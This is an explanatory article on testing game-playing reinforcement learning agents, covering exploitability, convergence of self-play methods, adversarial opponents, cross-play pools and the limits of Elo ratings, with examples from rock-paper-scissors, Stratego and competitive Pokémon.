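# Testing reinforcement learning agents for failures that self-play does not reveal

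## Self-play, equilibrium and the worst-case opponent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. In self-play, the agent learns a game by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists Go, chess, poker and video games among the domains where self-play has produced strategies beyond human expertise.

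Developers usually judge an agent trained by self-play on its self-play results, its matches against a fixed set of opponents, or its similarity to recorded human behaviour. Each test samples only a narrow range of the situations the game allows. An agent can therefore pass all three and still lose to a simple opponent trained only to beat it, as leading Go programs have lost to learned opponents. Game theory explains how this can happen and provides a way to measure the weakness.

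### How an agent learns a game from itself

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. Its input is what the agent observes, and its output is a probability for each available action. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action, while a stochastic policy spreads it over several. After each action the environment returns a new observation and a reward, and training adjusts the network to raise the expected sum of rewards. In board games the reward is normally zero until the end, when it is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

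In a game, the reward depends on the opponent as well as the agent, so training requires an opponent. In self-play, the agent plays against copies of itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) uses chess as an example. Swapping the two colours in the description of the board lets the policy that plays White play Black too. The opponent is then part of White's environment, and ordinary single-agent methods apply. Training only against the newest copy can fit the agent too closely to that copy's habits, so developers often save past versions and draw opponents from them.

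The strongest Go and chess programs add a second ingredient, a tree search that looks ahead from the current position. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described the best-known design, DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each move together with an estimate of the final result. Before each real move the program runs many simulated lines of play. At every position in a simulated line it follows the move with the highest value of

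$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

This is the form that Murphy gives. Q is the average result the search has found so far after the move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has passed through the position, n is the number of times it has tried the move there, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rates as likely and the search has seldom tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates that position's value, and the program averages the estimate into Q for the moves that led there. After the search, the program picks its real move according to how often the search tried each candidate. In training, the same kind of search chooses the moves for both sides, and the network learns to predict the search's move frequencies and the game's result.

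Visits are the number of positions the search examines before each move, and more visits generally mean stronger play. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and lost none of their 100 games. It needed so few because its network directed the search towards promising moves. However, a move to which the network gives a tiny probability receives few visits, so an error in the network can persist even after a lot of search.

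### Equilibrium and the minimax guarantee

Go, chess and two-player poker are zero-sum games, meaning one side's gain is the other side's loss. A best response to a fixed opponent is a strategy that scores highest against that opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

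For two-player zero-sum games there is a stronger result, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for games that a payoff table can describe. Write $u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ for the first player's average payoff when the players use policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. Then

$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)=v^*.$$

On the left, the first player commits to a policy and the second chooses the most harmful response. On the right, the second player commits first. Both orders give the same number, the value of the game. This equality gives the minimax guarantee, which is that a player with an equilibrium policy will average at least the value of the game against any opponent, even after announcing the policy in advance, as long as the individual random draws stay secret.

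The guarantee is attractive because developers seldom know which opponents an agent will face. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that maximising average reward directly makes sense only for a particular opponent or a known distribution of opponents, and that such a distribution may take too many resources to identify or may not exist.

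It also lets a tester grade one agent on its own. This is valid because, in two-player zero-sum games, a strategy from one equilibrium still forms an equilibrium with the opposing strategy from another, as *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) states. In other games this can fail, and different equilibria can give the players very different payoffs.

Self-play does not always reach an equilibrium. Murphy notes that convergence proofs exist for zero-sum games in which both players see everything, but that the learner may cycle between strategies in games with hidden information. The simplest case is rock-paper-scissors, where each player must choose without seeing the other's choice. If the current policy favours rock, training moves it towards paper, then scissors, then back to rock. This happens because the game is non-transitive: paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but scissors beats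 paper. Even in Go, which has no hidden information, a proof about where learning would end gives little information about a neural network after a finite training run, since the game has roughly $10^{170}$ decision points.

### A worked example

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action a third of the time, and the value of the game is 0. An agent might instead play rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%.

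Against a copy of itself, the agent wins whenever it has rock against scissors, paper against rock, or scissors against paper:

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.31.

It loses equally often, and the remaining 38% of games are draws. Its average is zero. An opponent who knows the agent's habits can do better than the copy:

| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average gain per game |
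|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.2 (against scissors) | 0.3 (against paper) | −0.1 |
| Paper | 0.5 (against rock) | 0.2 (against scissors) | +0.3 |
| Scissors | 0.3 (against paper) | 0.5 (against rock) | −0.2 |

An opponent who mixes the three actions earns a weighted average of the last column, so no mixture earns more than always playing paper. That is therefore the best response, and the agent loses an average of 0.3 per game against it.

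In a symmetric zero-sum game, every policy averages zero against an exact copy of itself, because the two copies must have equal averages that sum to zero. A self-play score of zero therefore gives no information about how the policy would do against its worst opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy and a policy that always plays rock both average zero in self-play. The equilibrium policy also averages zero against its worst opponent, but the policy that always plays rock loses every game to an opponent that always plays paper.

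### Exploitability and NashConv

Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent gains over the value of the game. For a single agent in the first player's seat it is

$$v^*-\min_{\pi_2}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2),$$

which in the example is 0 − (−0.3) = 0.3. At equilibrium it is zero.

Research papers more often report a figure for a pair of policies, one in each seat. Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019), in *OpenSpiel*, the paper that accompanies a widely used software library for games research, give the standard definitions. For each player $i$, take the amount that the player could gain by switching to a best response while everyone else stays put. NashConv is the sum of these amounts over the players:

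$$\text{NashConv}(\pi)=\sum_i\left[\max_{\pi_i'}u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-u_i(\pi)\right],$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all players other than $i$. In a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability is half of that sum, and it simplifies to

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=\tfrac12\left[\max_{\pi_1'}u_1(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2')\right].$$

The two players' values for the game cancel, so a tester can compute exploitability without first solving the game. Exploitability is what a worst-case opponent would earn on average by playing half the games in each seat.

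With the 50/30/20 policy in both seats, each player could gain 0.3 by switching to paper, so NashConv is 0.6 and exploitability, which is half of NashConv, is 0.3. If the equilibrium policy plays one of the seats instead, NashConv falls to 0.3 and exploitability to 0.15, although the flawed policy has not changed. Exploitability therefore describes a single agent only when that agent plays both seats.

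Papers define exploitability differently, which can cause errors of a factor of two. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) halves the sum, as Murphy and Rudolph and colleagues do, whereas *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses the term for the undivided sum. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a replication study, warns that original papers may report either quantity, and puts all values on the halved scale. Exploitability also depends on how games are scored. A Go program that loses every game to its best response, with either colour, has an exploitability of 1 if a loss counts −1 and a win 1. If a loss counts 0 and a win 1, the payoffs sum to one, so the formula needs a correction for that constant, and the same program has an exploitability of 0.5.

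Exact figures exist only for games of modest size, since finding a true best response means working through the whole game. Rudolph and colleagues wrote code that does this in roughly 30 to 90 seconds for five games, the largest with about 27 million distinct situations from a player's point of view. Go is far too large for this method, so the tester trains an opponent against a fixed copy of the agent, called the victim. Fixing the victim turns the game into an ordinary single-agent learning problem. An opponent trained to beat the victim through ordinary moves, without tampering with its inputs, is called an adversarial policy. The amount this opponent wins above the value of the game is a lower bound on the amount the best response would win above it. If a training run finds no winning strategy, one may still exist.

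### Three questions for an evaluator

A policy with low exploitability may still fail to take full advantage of a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy only ties on average with an opponent who always plays rock, although always playing paper would win every round. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured the same effect in Leduc poker, a small version of poker. A policy very close to equilibrium, with an exploitability of about 0.00001, won only 30% of the maximum possible winnings against a badly flawed learned agent.

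An evaluator needs to know both how well an agent does against likely opponents and how badly the worst opponent can beat it. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) argue that neither measure is enough alone, and their data support this. They collected 43 programs, most of them competition entries from the early 2000s, that play rock-paper-scissors in matches of 1,000 throws. One program, Phasenbott, averaged 232 points a match against a randomly drawn member of the collection but lost 112 to its worst opponent there. Another, Shofar, averaged only 152 but lost at most 17. Which program is better depends on whether anyone is likely to look for its weakness.

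Worst-case performance can also fail to distinguish agents of very different strength. Timbers and colleagues compare two chess programs, a strong one that loses to one clever line of play and one that always resigns. Both have the maximum exploitability.

Those two differ partly in how often the failure would come up, which is a third thing to measure. Suppose a program plays evenly with its usual opponents, except that it always loses after one odd opening, which they happen to choose in one game out of 10,000. Its average score against them is −0.0001, too close to zero to detect in an ordinary match. An opponent who knows about the opening and can always reach it wins every game. The failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may matter most to someone who runs the program millions of times among people who aren't trying to defeat it.

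Different tests cover each of these. Matches against a pool of opponents, games with people and comparisons with recorded human behaviour all address performance against likely opponents. They are informative only to the extent that the sampled opponents resemble those the agent will meet. Self-play is an extreme case because it samples only one opponent. To measure worst-case performance, the tester needs a best response to the agent, which can be computed exactly in small games and approximated by learning in large ones. A single learned opponent may exploit only one flaw, so a search for many different failure situations can reveal more, but the resulting list doesn't show how often each failure occurs. To estimate a frequency, the tester must state how often each kind of situation arises in use, then sample from that distribution. Plain sampling is slow when failures are rare. For example,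 the losing opening above has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 10,000 independent games.

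## What a self-play result does and does not show

If each copy moves first half the time, an agent's average score against its own copy is zero however weak the agent is, even in games where moving first is an advantage. If the tester records only the first player's score, the result reflects both the strength of the policy and the advantage of moving first. For example, Rudolph and colleagues found that the first player can win every game of Dark Hex on a 3×3 board. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite edges, and in the dark version neither sees the other's moves. A first player who always wins this game in self-play may be playing perfectly or may be facing a copy that defends badly.

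Games against saved earlier versions are more useful because the two sides differ. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, describe Ataraxos, a self-play program for the board game Stratego. They saved 22 versions during training and had most pairs play 2,000 games. Later versions generally beat earlier ones, so training kept improving the program relative to its past versions.

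An agent can keep beating its previous version without getting closer to equilibrium. A rock-paper-scissors learner that switches from always rock to always paper to always scissors beats its previous version in every game, yet its exploitability stays at 1. Testing against all earlier versions would expose this cycle, since scissors loses to rock, but it would not expose a flaw that all the versions share. If every version of a chess program loses to an unusual opening that none of them plays, each new version can beat all the old ones and still have the flaw.

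A loss is more informative than a win. If the newest version loses to an old one by an average of 0.2 points a game, with each side moving first in half the games, the newest version's exploitability is at least 0.2, because a best response to it does at least as well as the old version did.

### What the convergence theorems require

Some forms of self-play provably approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The oldest is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951 and Julia Robinson proved to converge the same year. In each round, the learner computes a best response to the average of all its earlier policies, then includes that response in the average. To play the average in a game with many moves, the learner picks one of these policies at random before the game and follows it to the end.

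In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with rock goes through these rounds:

| Round | Policy added | Rock / paper / scissors so far | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Paper | 1 / 1 / 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Paper | 1 / 2 / 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1 / 2 / 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1 / 2 / 2 | 0.20 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1 / 2 / 3 | 0.17 |
| 7 | Rock | 2 / 2 / 3 | 0.14 |
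| 8 | Rock | 3 / 2 / 3 | 0.13 |
| 9 | Rock | 4 / 2 / 3 | 0.11 |
| 10 | Paper | 4 / 3 / 3 | 0.10 |

After round 3, for instance, the average plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds. Paper and scissors both gain an average of a third of a point per game against it. In the table, such ties go to the new action. If they go to the current action instead, exploitability after ten rounds is 0.3 rather than 0.1, so the speed of convergence can depend on small details.

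The average improves, but each policy in the second column is a single fixed action with an exploitability of 1. A developer who trains this way and then deploys only the latest policy therefore cannot rely on the theorem.

The proofs for other methods have similar conditions. Double oracle also collects best responses, but it computes the equilibrium of the smaller game in which players can choose only policies from the collection, then adds a best response to that equilibrium. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) does not use best responses. It separately reduces regret at every decision point, where regret is the gap between what a better policy would have scored in a situation and what the tested policy scored. The proof again applies to the average policy over the whole run.

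All these proofs concern the limit of many rounds, and convergence can be slow even when every calculation is exact. Rudolph and colleagues ran fictitious play for 512 rounds on four games played on 3×3 boards. It solved Dark Hex almost perfectly. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where neither player sees the other's marks, exploitability was still 0.10. In the "abrupt" versions, where a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn, it was 0.19 for Dark Hex and 0.29 for Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. (The appendix with these figures uses the undivided sum, so they may be half as large on the halved scale.) A variant of CFR reached about 0.001 or less in all four games in the same number of rounds.

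Deep reinforcement learning relaxes all of these conditions. A network trained for a limited time replaces the exact best response, and it may miss a weakness that an exact response would exploit. Each round is a full reinforcement learning problem, so developers can run far fewer rounds. Averaging is also harder, because averaging the weights of several networks does not generally give the average of their policies. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers often have to store the earlier agents or train another network to imitate their average.

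### Why plain policy gradients can cycle

A simpler approach is to drop the collection and train the newest policy against itself with a policy-gradient method. The method changes the policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises expected reward fastest against the current opponent.

Matching pennies shows what can go wrong. Each player chooses heads or tails, and the first player wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ. Let $x$ be the first player's probability of heads minus the probability of tails, and let $y$ be the same quantity for the second player. The first player's average payoff is $xy$, and the equilibrium is $x=y=0$, where both players choose at random. If both take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, then

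$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\eta y,\qquad y_{\text{new}}=y-\eta x.$$

Squaring the two equations and adding them gives

$$x_{\text{new}}^2+y_{\text{new}}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

The players circle the equilibrium, and every step takes them slightly further from it. With $\eta=0.1$ and a start at $x=0.1$, $y=0$, the distance from equilibrium grows from 0.1 to 1 in about 463 steps. Exploitability rises from 0.05 to at least 0.5, although each player adjusts correctly to the other's current policy at every step. The average position over a full circle is roughly the equilibrium, which is why averaging helps methods whose latest policy never converges.

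A penalty for departing from random play can stop the spiral if it is strong enough for the size of the steps. Suppose each step also shrinks both $x$ and $y$ by a fraction $\eta\alpha$. The factor $1+\eta^2$ then becomes $(1-\eta\alpha)^2+\eta^2$. With $\eta=\alpha=0.1$ this is 0.9901, so the players spiral inwards. With the same $\eta$ but $\alpha=0.01$ it is about 1.008, so they still spiral outwards.

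Sokota and colleagues credit this kind of coordination for the stable training of Ataraxos. They started with strong penalties and large updates, then reduced both. When they relaxed the penalties too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play stopped being random. As a result, it could learn little more and was often easy to exploit.

Random play is the equilibrium of matching pennies, so the penalty does no harm there. In most games it pulls the policy towards a compromise that, as Yu and colleagues note, can remain exploitable. They therefore solve the penalized game repeatedly, each time penalizing departures from the previous solution instead of from random play. They proved that this procedure converges to an equilibrium, but only for a version that works through the entire game at each update. They list no guarantee for NashPG, the practical version, which learns from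 sampled games. R-NaD, the related method behind DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash, has a guarantee only if the learner solves every round exactly, and that guarantee does not carry over directly to the neural network version.

### Positions that self-play seldom reaches

Even a stable learner trains on the positions that its own policies reach. The probability of reaching a position in one game is the product of the probabilities of the moves and chance events that lead to it, so positions that need several unlikely moves are extremely rare.

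Suppose a position arises only if the opponent makes five particular moves, each of which the self-play policy chooses with probability 0.01. Suppose also that the agent's own replies always allow it. The probability of reaching the position is

$$0.01^5=10^{-10},$$

or about once in ten billion games. Ataraxos trained on 163 million finished games, and a run of that length would have about a 1.6% chance of meeting the position even once. DeepNash used about 5.5 billion games, which would raise the chance to about 42%. One encounter would teach a network very little. An opponent who wants the position, however, simply plays the five moves and reaches it in every game.

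Training can also make the position rarer over time. If the agent learns early that the five moves are bad, it and its copies stop playing them, so it no longer gets practice at punishing them. More randomness in self-play makes the position more common. If each of the five moves had a probability of 0.03, the position would come up once in about 41 million games, or about four times in a run as long as Ataraxos's.

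An exact equilibrium policy would be safe from this, because the minimax guarantee holds against every opponent, including one who heads straight for the rare position. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the paper on DeepNash, presents that guarantee as the appeal of equilibrium. The equilibrium policy may still make mistakes in the rare position. If the opponent loses an average of 0.4 points by making the five unusual moves, the policy could lose up to 0.4 points on average afterwards and still secure the value of the game.

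A learned approximation has no such protection, because self-play weights each position by how often it occurs. If a mistake in the rare position turns a certain win into a certain loss, the average self-play result changes by only $2\times10^{-10}$ points per game. But if an opponent can force that position from either seat, the mistake makes the exploitability 1.

A position that the agent rarely or never met in training is called off-distribution. A network may still handle such positions correctly by generalizing from similar ones, and in a large game it has to do this constantly. How well it does so has to be tested. Ataraxos uses a separate network, trained on self-play games, to estimate the opponent's hidden pieces. Sokota and colleagues randomly switched off parts of this network during training, a standard technique called dropout, to help it cope with opponents who play very differently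 from Ataraxos, such as humans.

One experiment by Sokota and colleagues shows how improvement against oneself can fail to carry over to other opponents. Before each move, Ataraxos simulates continuations in which its own network plays both sides, then shifts its policy towards the moves that did best. A penalty limits how far the policy can move from the network's original one. Without search, the program had an Elo rating of 2095 (higher is stronger). Search with the penalty raised the rating to 2218, while search without the penalty lowered it to 1733. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search was fitting quirks of its own network that other opponents do not share.

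### How much non-transitivity real games contain

Whether beating one's own copies is real progress depends on the game. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, made this precise by splitting any such game into two parts. Write $\phi(v,w)$ for the average payoff of policy $v$ against policy $w$, and $f(v)$ for the average payoff of $v$ against all the policies under consideration. Then

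$$\phi(v,w)=\big[f(v)-f(w)\big]+c(v,w).$$

The bracket is the transitive part, in which each policy has a single level of strength and the stronger policy wins. The remainder, $c$, is the cyclic part, which averages to zero over the opponents for each policy.

Suppose agent A beats agent B by 0.5 points a game, B beats agent C by 0.5, and C beats A by 0.2. If an agent's strength is its average margin against all three agents, counting a match against itself as zero, the strengths are 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C.

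| Match | Result | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| B against C | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| C against A | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

A is the strongest player on average but loses to C, the weakest. Ratings that give each player one number can rank the three but cannot represent the cycle, which in this example affects every result more than the differences in average strength do.

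Self-play is sound in a game with no cyclic part, because any gain against a copy is an equal gain against every other opponent. In an entirely cyclic game, a gain against one opponent is a loss against another. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that learners facing cyclic games should build a varied population of policies instead of pursuing a single strongest one. Their method for doing so outperformed plain self-play in Colonel Blotto, a game where players divide troops among several battlefields.

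Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) gave a more favourable picture in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. The top's height represents skill, and its width represents the amount of non-transitivity at that level of skill. The top is wide in the middle and narrows towards its upper tip. They attribute the width to early moves, which in a long game let players identify each other before either has lost the chance to win. One can therefore construct strategies that beat each other in almost any pattern. They proved that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Near perfect play, players have fewer moves that do not lose the game, which leaves less room for such patterns.

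"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" tests the idea in its title by sorting collected strategies for nine games, including tic-tac-toe and StarCraft II, into layers. The first layer holds the strategies used by an equilibrium of the whole collection, the second holds those used by an equilibrium of what remains, and so on. The layers were large at middling levels of skill and small at high levels. The paper also proves that if a learner's population includes a complete layer, any policy it finds that beats everyone in the population must be in a better layer. A large enough population can therefore carry training past the large middle layers, after which cycles should matter less.

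Balduzzi and Czarnecki co-wrote both papers, and the two results are compatible. The remaining dispute is over how close an agent must be to perfect play before cycles stop mattering. By definition, cycles cannot hurt an agent that plays an exact equilibrium. But an agent may be better than every human and still be far from perfect, and neither paper gives a way to measure that distance in a large game.

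The evidence for the narrow tip also depends on which strategies the researchers collected. Strong agents produced by similar search or training methods tend to resemble one another, and a collection of them will look transitive if it includes no opponent trained specifically to beat the best one. The 22 versions of Ataraxos have the same limitation because they all come from a single training run. Learned opponents have beaten leading Go programs, which is direct evidence that a game can remain non-transitive at a very high level of skill.

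### The evidence in favour of self-play

The largest direct comparison favored plain self-play over methods with convergence proofs, contrary to what the theory so far might suggest. In a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Rudolph and colleagues compared seven deep learning algorithms on five games. The games were the four on 3×3 boards and a version of Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice.

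One algorithm came from each of the families with proofs: NFSP from fictitious play, PSRO from double oracle and ESCHER from CFR. R-NaD was the fourth, and the other three, PPO, PPG and MMD, were general policy-gradient methods running in self-play. For each of the 35 combinations of game and algorithm, the team tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, or 5,250 training runs in total. They then reran the five best settings for each combination with ten new seeds, adding 1,750 runs, to guard against settings that had looked good only by luck.

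Every run lasted 10 million steps, and every final policy received an exact exploitability score, which covers all possible opponents, including those that steer play into positions self-play never visited. The policy-gradient methods did best and were roughly equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was not competitive in any game. PSRO found an equilibrium of Dark Hex in some runs, but in the tuning stage its median exploitability was close to 1, the maximum, in all four board games. Direct matches between the algorithms gave a similar ranking.

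The policies were still some way from equilibrium. MMD's reported exploitability was about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. At 0.20, a worst-case opponent would win about 60% of games and lose 40%, if there were no draws. That is much better than the complete collapse that the coverage argument allows. Abrupt Dark Hex has about 27 million distinct situations, so a run of 10 million steps cannot have visited most of them. The network must have handled many unfamiliar situations reasonably well.

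All three policy gradient methods rewarded the agent for keeping its play random, which serves the same purpose as the penalty in matching pennies. The best average results came when the weight on this reward was between 0.05 and 0.2, well above the 0 to 0.01 that popular software libraries use by default. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have underrated policy gradients because they tuned them badly.

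The team acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Four of the five games are closely related. The team tested only one algorithm from each older family, although PSRO alone has dozens of variants, and some algorithms might have caught up with longer training. Later work by Yu and colleagues is consistent with the comparison's findings. They built NashPG on standard policy gradients and found that its exploitability was comparable to or lower than that of earlier methods on three small games.

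In these games, then, a well-tuned self-play learner can reach moderately low exploitability even though no theorem guarantees that it will. This result supports self-play as a training method, but it does not make the self-play score a better test, because the team could rank the algorithms this way only by comparing their exact exploitability.

Ataraxos extends the case to Stratego, a game far too large for exact scores. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece, and there are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements. Sokota and colleagues trained the program for less than $8,000, using about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash did. In 2025 it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion with more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player, winning 15,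 losing 1 and drawing 4. Ars Technica reported on the program on October 1, 2026, according to MIT News' *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI—until now*.

The match also tested whether a prepared opponent could find and exploit weaknesses in Ataraxos. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so a weakness he found in one game would still be there in the next. The series lasted three weeks, which gave him time to prepare, and he earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a $1,000 fee. According to the Ataraxos team's archive of the games, Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered the fixed strategy a large handicap. DeepNash faced an easier test in 2022, when it won 42 of 50 counted games on an online platform. Its opponents did not know that they were playing a program or that they could safely exploit the same weakness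 again.

In a second experiment, Niemeijer had more time to learn. He first played 50 games of Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side, against the policy network without search, with 21 wins, 26 losses and 3 draws. He then played 50 more against the full program, which arranged its pieces in the same way and had a similar style. Despite his experience, he did worse, with 14 wins, 31 losses and 5 draws.

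This is good evidence that a top human cannot easily find a winning strategy against Ataraxos, but weaker evidence about how well the best possible opponent would do. Niemeijer averaged −0.7 points a game in the main match, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, so his results do not show that the program is exploitable. They also put no upper bound on its exploitability, because he had 20 games to look for a weakness and a trained opponent could use millions. Sokota and colleagues do not report an exploitability figure for Ataraxos or results from an opponent trained against it. They have published the code, so for the cost of the original training run, another group could produce a similar program and train an opponent against a fixed copy.

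## Testing against a fixed pool of opponents

A pool of varied opponents covers more of a game than self-play does, because its members can play in ways that the agent's copies don't. They may be hand-written programs, imitations of human players, saved versions of the agent, or policies from other training runs. Games between separately trained policies are called cross-play. Every pair plays a set number of games, and the tester records the results in a cross-play matrix, where the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the share of games that agent $i$ won against agent $j$.

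The number of games needed to play every agent against every other grows roughly with the square of the pool's size. Eleven agents make 55 pairs. *Navigating the landscape of multiplayer games* analyses a matrix of 888 StarCraft II agents, which make 393,828 pairs. Playing 100 games per pair would take about 39 million games, and the results would still be noisy, because two equally strong agents will often finish anywhere between 40–60 and 60–40.

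### From matches to ratings

Testers usually reduce the matrix to one number per agent. The commonest is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess and which evaluators now also apply to language models, as *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes. If two agents have ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the predicted probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$\hat p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(r_i-r_j)/400}}.$$

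A lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points to 91%. In live play, each game moves a player's rating up or down in proportion to the difference between the result and the prediction. With a full matrix, the tester can fit all the ratings at once. Inverting the formula converts each observed win rate $p$ into a gap of $400\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$ points, and the tester picks the ratings whose differences come closest to these gaps. If every pair has played, an agent's rating is its average gap to all the agents in the pool, counting zero for itself. A score of 100–0 implies an infinite gap, so the tester has to cap the gap.

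### VGC-Bench

*VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to competitive Pokémon. Each player brings a team of six creatures, picks four for the battle and controls two at a time. Both players choose their moves simultaneously. There are roughly $10^{139}$ possible teams.

The pool had eleven agents. Three were rule-based programs, one was a small language model with a basic prompt, and one was a network that imitated recorded human games. The other six learned by reinforcement learning for about five million steps each. They used self-play, fictitious play or double oracle, and started from scratch or from the imitation network. Fictitious play here meant training against randomly drawn past versions. The final response entered the pool, and the convergence theorem for fictitious play does not cover that response.

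The team repeated the experiment with sets of 1, 3, 10 and 30 Pokémon teams, and each pair of agents played 100 games. These are some of the results with one team:

| Agent | Elo | Wins against fictitious play | Wins against fictitious play from imitation | Wins against double oracle | Wins against the best rule-based program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play from imitation | 1768 | 17 | – | 83 | 78 |
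| Fictitious play | 1717 | – | 83 | 38 | 60 |
| Double oracle | 1573 | 62 | 17 | – | 0 |

Fictitious play beat its imitation-initialized version 83–17, that version beat double oracle 83–17, and double oracle beat fictitious play 62–38. Even the closest of these results, 62–38, is a gap that equally strong agents would produce only about 2% of the time. The top-rated agent also lost 39–61 to plain self-play, and double oracle lost all 100 games to a rule-based program.

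Angliss and colleagues then took the highest-rated agent for each of the four set sizes, held it fixed and trained an opponent against it, starting from the imitation network. After 3 million steps, each of the four opponents won about 100% of its games.

The three-team result shows most clearly how little the pool had revealed. The top-rated agent, self-play from imitation, beat every other member of the pool, winning at least 59 of 100 games against each. Larger team sets generally made the matrices look more transitive, which made a weakness harder to spot, but the agents remained just as easy to beat. For agents trained on several teams, though, the benchmark defines exploitability by the worst pairing of teams, so a 100% loss rate need not hold for every pairing.

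The one-team agent won some of its games against a player who had qualified for the Pokémon World Championships, although strong players adapted to it after enough games.

### What a single rating leaves out

One number per agent cannot represent a cycle, and the three Pokémon agents that beat one another in turn show how large the resulting errors can be. Fitting Elo to these three agents alone gives 63 points above average for fictitious play, 0 for the version from imitation and 63 below average for double oracle. The predictions are then:

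| Match | Predicted win rate | Observed win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play against its version from imitation | 59% | 83% |
| Version from imitation against double oracle | 59% | 83% |
| Double oracle against fictitious play | 33% | 62% |

Elo ratings can predict the wrong winner when programs beat each other in a cycle. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) fitted Elo to eight Go programs, including a version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that used only its policy network, another that used only its value network, and an older program called Zen. The policy version beat Zen in every game, Zen beat the value version 60% of the time, and the value version beat the policy version 70% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of these three matches. Giving each program two extra numbers to describe cyclic matchups corrected both predictions. This model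 can describe a known cycle, but it contains no information about opponents outside the pool.

### How the choice of pool changes the ranking

Among the three Pokémon agents alone, fictitious play ranks first. In the full pool of eleven, the version of fictitious play that started from imitation leads plain fictitious play by 51 points. On the standard Elo scale, that lead predicts a 57% chance of beating plain fictitious play, but the version from imitation lost their match 17–83. Its lead comes largely from bigger wins over weak opponents. For example, it won 94 games against a program that always picks the most powerful move, while plain fictitious play won 52. If the tester keeps only the six agents trained by reinforcement learning, plain fictitious play has the best average win rate, at 66%, and the version from imitation falls to 58%.

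Duplicates can distort a ranking too. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. All three have equal ratings. If a second copy of C joins the pool, B has another opponent it usually beats and A has another it usually loses to. The fitted ratings then put B about 200 points above average and A about 200 below, even though A still beats B 99% of the time. Balduzzi and colleagues use this example to show that near-duplicates can decide which agent ranks first. Near-duplicates are common because saved versions from one training run often play alike.

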